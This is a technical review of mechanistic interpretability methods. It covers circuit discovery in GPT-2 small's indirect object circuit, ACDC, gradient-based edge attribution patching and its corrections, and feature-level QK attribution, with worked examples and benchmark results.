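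### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using prompts with three unrelated names as the corrupted input. They first patched each head's direct route to the logits. Patching this route for two heads in layer 9 and one in layer 10 caused large drops in the logit difference. These heads are the name movers, which attend to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59.

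Wang and colleagues next asked what makes the name movers prefer Mary to John. They set the values aside because the heads seemed to copy the names. They also set the keys aside because Mary's name comes before either name is repeated, so its key can't contain information about which one will be. That left the queries at the last token. Path patching into them identified four heads, two each in layers 7 and 8, which the researchers named S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to John's first occurrence and less to Mary. They plotted the changes in attention and logit difference but didn't state their sizes.

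They repeated the procedure on the S-inhibition heads and then on the heads that feed those. The main chain uses each type of edge into a head:

| Sender | What it changes | Position of that input |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Keys of the induction heads | The token after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Values of the S-inhibition heads | The second "John" |
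| S-inhibition heads | Queries of the name movers | The last token |
| Name movers | Logits | The last token |

The heads that detect the repeated name therefore affect the name movers' queries through the S-inhibition heads.

Wang and colleagues do give figures for patching the S-inhibition heads' whole outputs. They built prompts that separate two signals these heads could send, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. The table shows the resulting logit difference, which is negative when the model gives John the higher logit.

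| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone reverses the model's preference, while inverting the name signal alone roughly halves the logit difference. With both inverted, the name movers attend to John and copy his name.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) gives the clearest figures for how a patch between heads changes attention. It studied two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the input these heads read from the name movers was replaced with values from prompts with unrelated names, the extra attention weight on Mary over John almost disappeared, falling to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. The name movers act at the last token, so the change probably went through the queries. This change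 also helps explain self-repair, because a head that no longer attends to Mary also stops lowering the logit of her name.

### What later work revised

The query connection has held up well in a test that used no patching. Chen and colleagues divided credit for the output among earlier components in a single forward pass. On the query side of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among earlier heads and appeared in every case. On the key side, their median rank was 10 and they appeared in 48% of cases. The ranking excludes the first layer, whose components receive high credit whether or not the prompt contains the task. This difference between queries and keys supports the decision to concentrate on queries, although a component can receive credit without being causally necessary.

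Later work gives less support to the idea that a single circuit performs the task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They found that GPT-2 small's circuits form distinct groups, depending largely on which name comes first, and that heads receive different signals in different groups. Averaging over both name orders, as Wang and colleagues did, can therefore merge two mechanisms into one diagram.

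The circuit is supposed to discard the repeated name and output the other, but this rule is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated Mary's name, so that both names occurred twice and the rule favoured neither. The logit difference fell to 1.23, but the model still preferred Mary about 77% of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses prompts that name Mary three times and John twice. For these prompts, a circuit that suppressed the most frequent name would answer "John".

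### Searching over all edges

Path patching by hand depends on the researcher's choice of which receiver and which input to examine next. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). It starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component it replaces one incoming edge with its corrupted value, and removes the edge permanently if

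D(model, graph without the edge) − D(model, graph with the edge) < τ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect object task, one run kept nine heads, all from the 26 in the manual circuit.

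Agreement with the manual circuit is a weaker test for edges than for heads. Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads. Conmy and colleagues built a reference circuit of 1,041 edges from this description by joining every head in one class to every head in the next, and some of those edges may do nothing.

ACDC tests each edge once, using a separate forward pass, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) states. With 50 prompts and one input per head, the indirect object run took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. ACDC is too slow for large models, so researchers often estimate edge effects from gradients instead.

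The search can also miss heads that lower the correct answer's logit. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as their measure, ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold. It found them when they used the divergence with a very low threshold, but the resulting circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

Redundancy causes a less visible problem. If either of two edges is enough by itself, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect on a copying task in five Pythia models. Repeated runs on the same kind of input kept different edges, but the resulting circuits were functionally interchangeable. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. So an edge's absence from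 one ACDC circuit is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Treating edges separately can greatly affect a circuit's accuracy. In the same study, keeping all of a sender's outgoing edges instead of only the ones ACDC had selected raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so the unselected edges can contribute much of the accuracy.

### Edges at particular positions

ACDC, as usually run, treats an edge as the same connection at every token. But the indirect object circuit depends on position, because the S-inhibition heads read the second "John" and write at the last token. Conmy and colleagues give another example, from a small model that completes Python documentation. One head in that model has a different role at each of two positions, and ACDC's output doesn't separate the two roles.

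In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two errors that pooling positions can cause. An edge that helps at one token and hurts at another can have a total effect near zero, so a search discards it. An edge with a small effect at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token. They compared rankings of GPT-2 small's edges, based on gradient estimates, on the indirect object task. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while changing the data sample changed 3.9%. Replacing the largest score at any position with the sum over positions changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between data samples.

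Their alternative gives each edge a token position. Key and value edges get two positions, one for the token that supplies the key or value and one for the token where the head reads it. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than conventional ones and matched the model's behaviour equally well. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a conventional circuit that needs an edge at one token has to keep it at every token.

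Treating each token position separately makes the search much larger. The usual indirect object prompt has 14 tokens, so GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges become about 455,000, even before key and value edges are split by query token. Positions also have to correspond across prompts. Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of different lengths by labelling spans of text, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can assign the labels, but the spans have to come in the same order in every prompt.

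### What the result depends on

An edge identifies a sender and a receiver, but not what information passes between them. The S-inhibition heads send a signal about a name and a signal about a position, and a patch from a prompt with three unrelated names disrupts both. A different corrupted prompt can make the same connection look much weaker. When Wang and colleagues used prompts with a different repeated name in the same positions, patching the S-inhibition heads' outputs lowered the logit difference only from 3.55 to 2.45. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence on the chosen prompts as a general weakness of circuit discovery. Identifying the information sent requires splitting the attention score into features or directions.

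The result also depends on the state of the other routes. Suppose that a name mover scores Mary and John equally at 2, and that four S-inhibition heads each lower John's score by 1. With all four active, the scores are 2 and −2, and Mary gets 98.2% of the attention. Cutting the query edges one after another gives:

| Edges cut | John's score | Attention to Mary | Drop from this cut |
|---|---|---|---|
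| 0 | −2 | 0.982 | |
| 1 | −1 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.231 |

The four edges are identical, but the last one cut has eight times the effect of the first. Cutting each edge by itself lowers the attention by 0.029, which adds up to 0.118 across the four, but cutting all four together lowers it by 0.482. Real searches can miss S-inhibition heads in a similar way. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a gradient-based search dropped some of these heads when it kept few edges, because each scored low by itself.

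The routes after the receiver also affect the measured result. In step 4 of path patching, backup name movers and the heads that suppress names can respond to the name movers' altered output, so the logit difference may fall by less than expected from the change in attention. Recording the name movers' attention weights in the same run avoids this problem and requires no extra forward pass.

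## Estimating edge effects with gradients

Exact patching takes one forward pass per edge, or 32,491 passes for each prompt pair in GPT-2 small. Gradients can estimate the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the patch. This assumption is weakest for edges into a head's query or key, which determine which positions the head attends to, because their effects pass through the softmax.

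### Edge attribution patching

As before, write x for the vector that a component reads in the clean run and δ for the change in one sender's output between the two runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) doesn't measure how the patch changes L, the number that summarises the behaviour, but estimates it with a first-order Taylor expansion:

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ δ · ∂L/∂x

The gradient ∂L/∂x gives the rate at which L changes with each coordinate of the receiver's input in the clean run. It is the same for every sender, so the method takes little compute. One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives the senders' corrupted outputs, and a forward and a backward pass on the clean prompt give everything else. Estimating each edge's effect then takes one dot product.

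For an edge into a head's query at position i, the chain rule splits the estimate into a sum over source positions:

δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂sᵢⱼ) · (δᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ)

The gradient on the left includes only the path through the query. If we ignore normalisation, the second factor on the right is the exact change in the attention score, so the first error arises in the softmax. For an edge into a value, the attention weights don't change, so the estimate is exact at the head's output. The layers after the head introduce errors for both kinds of edge.

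Neel Nanda proposed the approximation under the name attribution patching, and Syed and colleagues tested it on edges in 2023. In the small model that completes Python documentation, they compared the estimates with exact patching and found an R² of only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the most extreme edge, they moved the sender's output gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. L changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the clean end overestimated the total change.

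EAP's ranking of edges nevertheless matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC's on two of three tasks. A ranking can be useful even if the estimated effect sizes are wrong, as long as the important edges score higher than the others. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommended combining them this way.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

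A gradient taken only at the clean run can be close to zero even if L changes a lot further along. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by combining EAP with integrated gradients, an older method for measuring how much each input contributes to a network's output. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts. With z for the clean token embeddings and z′ for the corrupted ones, the score is

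δ · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L/∂x, with the gradient taken at the input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

for k from 1 to m. They used m = 5, which makes the method about five times as expensive as EAP.

EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which EAP can't use. Before any patch, the divergence between the patched and unpatched models is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient in the clean run is also zero. EAP-IG takes gradients on blended inputs, where they are not zero.

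On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits chosen with EAP-IG preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as circuits chosen with EAP. Circuits based on exact patching scores sometimes did better than both.

### Where these methods stand now

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) compares such rankings on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. It builds circuits of increasing size from the highest-ranked edges and averages the share of the model's logit difference that each circuit retains. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 0.27 for a random ranking, 0.93 for EAP, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 2.13 for GIM, the paper's own gradient method.

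A method that learns its ranking of edges has since overtaken the older methods. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train one number per edge by gradient descent so that circuits of every size perform well. Their method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Researchers still use the older methods. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores components with both EAP and EAP-IG.

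These benchmark scores don't measure how accurately a method estimates the effect of an edge. A score above 1 means the circuits produce a larger logit difference than the full model, for example because they leave out components that oppose the answer. A method that learns to leave out such components can score far above 1 without estimating any edge's effect correctly.

### A saturated softmax

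Suppose a head reads two positions, and the first has a score 8 higher than the second. The first position gets a weight of 0.99966. Patching a query edge lowers the gap from 8 to −2. The first position's weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.880, so the head now attends mostly to the second.

The slope of the softmax in the clean run is 0.99966 × 0.00034 ≈ 0.00034. Multiplying it by −10 gives an estimated change of −0.0034, less than half a percent of the real one. The softmax is saturated, meaning that the weight is so close to 1 that small changes in score barely affect it. Gradients taken further along the score change give much better estimates:

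| Calculation | Change in the first position's weight |
|---|---|
| Exact | −0.880 |
| Gradient in the clean run | −0.0034 |
| One gradient, halfway along the score change | −0.452 |
| Average of five gradients, at gaps of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 | −0.892 |

According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large once its score rises by about log(1/α). In the example, the second position's weight is 0.00034, so its score has to rise by about 8 relative to the first. A change of 10 is therefore enough, but the gradient in the clean run does not show this.

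The estimate also depends on the direction of patching. Denoising the same edge raises the gap from −2 to 8, starting where the softmax is steep. The gradient there predicts a change of +1.05, much closer to the true +0.880. Comparing the estimates from both runs can therefore reveal saturation with little compute.

EAP-IG doesn't reproduce the five-step calculation in the table, because it interpolates the input embeddings, and the attention scores need not change linearly as the embeddings do. The fifth blended input is the clean prompt itself, so its gap is always 8. If the gap is 7 on the first blend, 8 on the other four, and drops to −2 only on the fully corrupted input, EAP-IG estimates a change of −0.0045, hardly better than EAP's estimate. If the gap is instead close to 0 on the first four blends, the estimate is about −2.0, although an attention weight can't change by more than 1.

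Arora and colleagues point out another mathematical flaw in the method. It multiplies the average gradient by the sender's total change, when each gradient should multiply only the change over its own step. The flaw seems to matter little in practice, since the two versions had average benchmark scores of 0.82 and 0.83 when ranking whole heads and MLPs.

### Recomputing the softmax

The most direct repair is to calculate the new attention weights exactly. Kramár and colleagues do this in AtP\*, their 2024 extension of attribution patching. They combine a head's corrupted query with its clean keys, apply the softmax, and use the gradient only from that point on:

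effect ≈ Σⱼ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ) · ∂L/∂Aⱼ

Here Aⱼ is the clean attention weight on position j and A′ⱼ is the recomputed one. For a key, the same calculation is repeated at every position that attends to it. In the example, recomputing the weight gives the exact change, −0.880. Correcting all of a model's queries and keys in this way takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

That figure is for patching a whole query or key. To correct an edge's score, the experimenter has to recompute the softmax for each sender, because the senders' effects on the attention weights aren't additive.

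The second part of AtP\* deals with components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises L by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by about 5%, the estimated total is zero and the component falls to the bottom of the ranking.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They add up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, and blocking any other layer gives zero. The component's score is 1.00/11, or about 0.09, which is high enough that it isn't overlooked. Taking absolute values discards the sign of the effect.

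Kramár and colleagues tested both changes on attention components in Pythia-12B. Many of the important components that the plain gradient ranked too low were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed the attention weights. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement.

AtP\* has made little difference on MIB. Its scores are within 0.03 of those for attribution patching in the eight comparisons that Arora and colleagues report for both methods. But these comparisons rank whole heads and MLPs and don't score queries and keys separately, so they are a poor test of a correction designed for queries and keys.

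### When several positions hold the same information

Edin and colleagues studied a different problem with the softmax. Let gⱼ be the rate at which L rises with the attention weight on position j. The gradient for that position's score is

∂L/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ · Σₖ Aₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ)

The gradient is close to zero if all the positions with substantial weight contribute the same thing, because attention that leaves one of them goes mostly to the others. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, but removing both moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

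The accuracy of the gradient estimate depends on the edge. Suppose the scores are 5, 5 and 0. A key edge at the first position changes only that position's score. If it lowers the score by 7, exact patching shows that the output falls by 0.003, so a small gradient estimate is correct. Only patching the first two keys together shows that they matter. A query edge can lower both of the first two scores by 7. The output then falls by 0.784, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.023, so EAP misses an effect that exact patching finds.

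GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) changes the backward pass in three ways to estimate such joint effects:

- It computes the gradient of a softmax with a temperature of 2, which divides the scores by 2 and so spreads attention more evenly.
- It treats the denominator in normalisation as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

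The first change also helps slightly with saturation. In the two-position example, it moves the estimate from −0.0034 to −0.088, which is a tenth of the real change.

Edin and colleagues illustrate the third change with a query of 4X and a key of 5X. At X = 3 their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting X to zero removes all of it. The gradient estimate of this change is 360, because it includes the full product once through the query and once through the key. Halving the estimate gives the right total. But if the graph has separate query and key edges, setting either input to zero alone also removes 180. Halving then gives each edge a score of 90, which is its share of the joint effect but only half the effect of patching that edge exactly.

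Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. Raising the temperature also brought gradients closer to the measured effect of removing the two largest attention scores together. That doesn't show that the raised temperature explains GIM's success, because removing GIM's other changes sometimes hurt it more. On a set of yes/no questions, Gemma-2 2B's score for how well GIM identified the input words the model relied on fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the raised temperature, to 0.37 without the fixed normalisation and to 0.09 without the halving. In some other settings, GIM did better without the raised temperature.

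They also acknowledge that a joint effect is the right target only if the intervention would change several scores together. GIM assumes that interventions always do this.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the gradient with rules for dividing credit among a component's inputs. As Arora and colleagues describe it, the backward pass treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. It holds the normalisation denominator fixed and treats an MLP's activation function as its input times a constant factor. As in attribution patching, the score is the resulting quantity multiplied by the change in the sender.

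RelP can be useful for MLPs, whose local gradients often poorly predict the effects of larger changes. But it holds the attention weights constant, so every query and key edge gets a score of zero, however large its effect. Feature edits with frozen attention miss these effects for the same reason.

Arora and colleagues tested a version that also assigns credit through queries and keys. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this raised the benchmark score from 0.25, about the level of a random ranking, to 1.41. The improvement fits the established account of that circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. But on the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 1.11 to 0.41. Averaged over all tasks, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.85.

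Two other methods that let credit flow through attention, GIM and AttnLRP (an earlier set of credit rules), did much better in the same comparison, scoring 1.31 and 1.32. Both also halve the credit at multiplications. Restoring the ordinary gradient through the softmax is therefore not enough by itself.

### A second-order correction

The next term of the Taylor expansion measures how the slope itself changes along the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add this term to the estimate:

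effect ≈ δ · ∂L/∂a + ½ · δᵀHδ

Here a is the output of the patched component and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to a. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly, so there is no need to build H. For a large patch, the method divides the path into K equal steps and applies the correction at each, which takes 2K backward passes. In theory, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

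The tests covered heads and MLPs in five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than comparison and factual completion. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
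|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Too expensive | 89.5 |

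Five correction steps reduce the error by 82% for Llama-3.1-8B on indirect objects but by only 6% for Gemma-2-9B on facts. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step more than doubles the error. Unlike EAP-IG, the integrated gradients in the table follow each head's own change in activation. They are about as accurate as the five-step correction on most tasks where both were feasible. However, Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days of GPU time per task for the largest models.

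A single step can fail, as it does for the saturated head. Adding the second-order term only changes the estimate from −0.0034 to −0.020, because the curvature in the clean run is almost as small as the slope. Five steps give −0.950, which is 8% too large in magnitude.

#### Deciding which scores to correct

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning sign. Their reliability score compares it with the original estimate:

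R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |δ · ∂L/∂a|)

A small R suggests that the first-order estimate is adequate, and an R near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate itself. Their workflow, Screen–Flag–Fix, has three stages:

1. **Screen** all components with attribution patching.
2. **Flag** those with an R above a chosen threshold.
3. **Fix** only the flagged estimates with the second-order correction.

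On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. But R requires the same second-order term as the one-step correction, so once an experimenter has calculated R for every component, that correction takes no additional computation. Flagging should save the most with corrections that need more compute, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

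The workflow can recover heads that attribution patching ranks too low. Head 11 in layer 4, a previous token head in GPT-2's indirect object circuit, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A circuit limited to the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left it out. The head's R was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

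R is less precise as a general test for inaccurate estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

The score can also fail to detect a saturated softmax. In the two-position example, R is 5, which clearly signals a problem. Suppose instead that L is the weight on the first position plus a term from a second route, through which the same patch lowers L by 0.2. The second-order term is unchanged, but the original estimate is now −0.203, so R drops to 0.08. Neither threshold flags the component, although the estimate leaves out most of the true effect of −1.08.

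### Does the error come from the softmax or from later layers?

Kramár and colleagues, and Edin and colleagues, attribute much of the error in gradient estimates to the attention softmax. Zhang and Wang argue instead that most of it comes from the network after the patched component. They compared the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function with the curvature of the whole route from the neuron to the output. Across three model families, the whole route's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

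This is strong evidence about MLP neurons, but it doesn't test whether recomputing the softmax helps with queries and keys. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on different components. In their attention tests, they patch a head's output, which comes after that head's own softmax. Any later head that receives this output has its own softmax, and they attribute the error from it to the downstream network. If the patch is instead on an edge into the later head's query, that same softmax is the first nonlinear step after the patch, so its error can count as local.

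They also found that GIM estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This shows that GIM is a poor substitute for exact patching of one head. It isn't evidence against attention self-repair, because GIM is meant to estimate the joint effect of changing several scores.

Other results suggest that the answer depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that holding the attention weights fixed preserved 0.90 of the effect of patching a whole internal state. If so little of the effect passes through attention weights, errors in the softmax can't account for much of it. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors for many MLP neurons on the same prompt had the same sign. All the neurons in a layer feed into the same later network, so these errors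 plausibly share a downstream cause.

The most relevant evidence for query and key edges comes from Pythia-12B, and it favours recomputing the softmax first. This completely removes the error from approximating the softmax but leaves any downstream error, which a second-order correction could still reduce. To determine how much each correction contributes, researchers would have to compare them, separately and together, against exact patching of the same edges.

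### What a score justifies before exact patching

A high score is a good reason to patch an edge exactly, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect, as the overestimated edges in the Python model show. Kramár and colleagues recommend running exact patches in descending order of absolute score, which removes the false positives. This is practical because a circuit usually depends on a small fraction of the components.

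A low score justifies much less, especially for an edge into a query or key. The method may have set the score to zero automatically, as RelP does for these edges and EAP does when L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The head may also be saturated. If it attends almost entirely to one position in the clean run and to another in the corrupted run, an experimenter should recompute the softmax before discarding any of its query or key edges.

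Zhang and colleagues use some of their exact patches on a sample of components drawn evenly from high, middle and low scores, because patching only the highest-scoring components doesn't show how accurate the other scores are. They add the sample's median error to every score they haven't checked, then use the remaining patches on the highest scores. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with checking only the highest scores for the same computing time.

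The sample has to include ordinary components. When the median error came from the highest-scoring components alone, the adjustment made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Checking only the highest scores already gave a nearly perfect list of the ten largest effects, so the method did little to improve it. Sampling is therefore most useful for conclusions that depend on the small effects, such as a claim that the remaining edges don't matter.

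Kramár and colleagues test that kind of claim by patching random groups of the components they haven't checked. If a group changes the output substantially, the ranking has missed something. If many groups have little effect, they can calculate an upper limit on the probability that a large effect remains.

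## Tracing an attention score back to features

To find out what information determines where a head attends, an analyst can write the residual stream at both the query and key positions as a sum of features. Because the attention score is bilinear, it then splits exactly into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. It involves no intervention, so its explanations of why a head attends where it does are hypotheses that still need causal tests.

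### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. It writes the stream at each position as

x = Σₙ aₙ dₙ + b + ε

where aₙ is the activation of feature n, dₙ is its decoder vector, b is a constant bias, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Substituting this sum for both vectors in the attention score gives one term for every pairing of a query-side item with a key-side item. For query-side feature m and key-side feature n, the term is

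aₘ aₙ · (dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ)

The bias and the error pair with each other and with every feature, so the terms add up to the score exactly.

Suppose that a head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" in the prompt about Aunt Sally, and that two features are active on each side. With invented numbers, the terms might be:

| Query side, at "Aunt" | Key side, at "Sally": name of an aunt or uncle | First name | Bias | Error |
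|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "Aunt" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A name comes next | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Error | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The largest term could come from activations of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5. All 16 terms sum to 6.4. The first column sums to 3.8, so removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from only the head's key should lower the score to 2.6.

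The two large terms between features lie on the diagonal, so the head combines two separate matches. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query-side "Mary" features interacted with key-side features for a token that follows "Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides interacted with each other. The cross terms were weak, so no single pair of directions could describe the score. The query-side bias also interacted with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of context. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a "dramatic oversimplification".

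### Finding the heads behind an edge in a graph

Every head has a score for every pair of positions, and most of these scores have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. To decide which scores to explain, Kamath and colleagues measure how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. They call this the head loading.

Head loadings are hard to compute in a graph built from transcoders, because an edge can span many layers. In each attention layer along the way, information can pass through any one of the H heads or stay in the residual stream. An edge that spans L attention layers therefore has (H + 1)^L routes. A model with 12 heads per layer has 371,293 routes across five layers and about 138 billion across ten.

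Placing features at every layer removes the problem. Each edge then joins features in adjacent layers, so it can pass through one head but not through a chain of them. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, the loading of a head is

loading = aₛ aₜ · (dₜᵀ W_OV dₛ) · Aᵢⱼ

with that head's own OV matrix and attention weight. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge. The rest of the edge passes through the MLP or stays in the residual stream.

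The loading measures how much a head carried along the edge, given its attention pattern, and QK attribution then explains the scores behind that pattern. A drawback of this approach is that the graph no longer uses transcoders, so its edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

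### Editing features only in the QK circuit

To test a QK attribution, an experimenter can edit a feature only in the input from which chosen heads compute their keys or queries. The heads' values and the rest of the model still use the unedited feature. This resembles patching a key or query edge, but it changes one feature instead of an upstream component's entire output. Any effect on the model's output must pass through the edited heads' attention patterns, which cannot change when a feature is edited with attention frozen.

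Kamath and colleagues scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" in the Aunt Sally prompt. They did this only on the key side, and only in the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". The edit did not change the values at "Sally", so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. This experiment supplies the step that the earlier attribution graph left out.

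Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to edit so many heads because of self-repair, with later heads attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't editing, they could get the same effect by editing fewer than half as many. An experimenter who edited only a few leading heads without freezing the others might therefore have seen little change and wrongly dismissed the feature. The researchers left a closer study of self-repair to future work.

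They also traced how "Sally" came to carry information about "Aunt". A common set of heads attends from "Sally" to the word before it, mostly because query-side features for first names interact with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". The analysis leaves out position. If a text contained several titled names, the heads would have to attend to the nearest title, and these feature pairs don't explain how they could.

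A similar edit worked on the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which the model completes with "grand". Inhibiting features for "opposite" on the query side made the model predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

#### Multiple choice

For the question about the end of World War II, the important heads' scores came largely from key-side "correct answer" features interacting with the query-side bias and with query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers by default, and the multiple-choice context strengthens this tendency.

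Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B, and then also injecting them at option A or option C. They present the resulting changes in the model's answer as validating the mechanism. Injecting the features elsewhere is the more specific test, since suppression alone could disrupt the model without showing what normally determines its answer.

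The account explains how the heads select an option that already carries a "correct answer" feature, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. In the graph, the "correct answer" features receive input from features that represent 1945 as the end of the war and from features in the question. Error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace this step further. The size of an error node shows how much the autoencoder missed, but not what the missing part represents.

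#### Checking whether a statement is true

The model outputs "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads, which they call concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set, the discordance heads, does so when they don't. Interactions between yellow and banana features raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while interactions between red and banana features do the reverse. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

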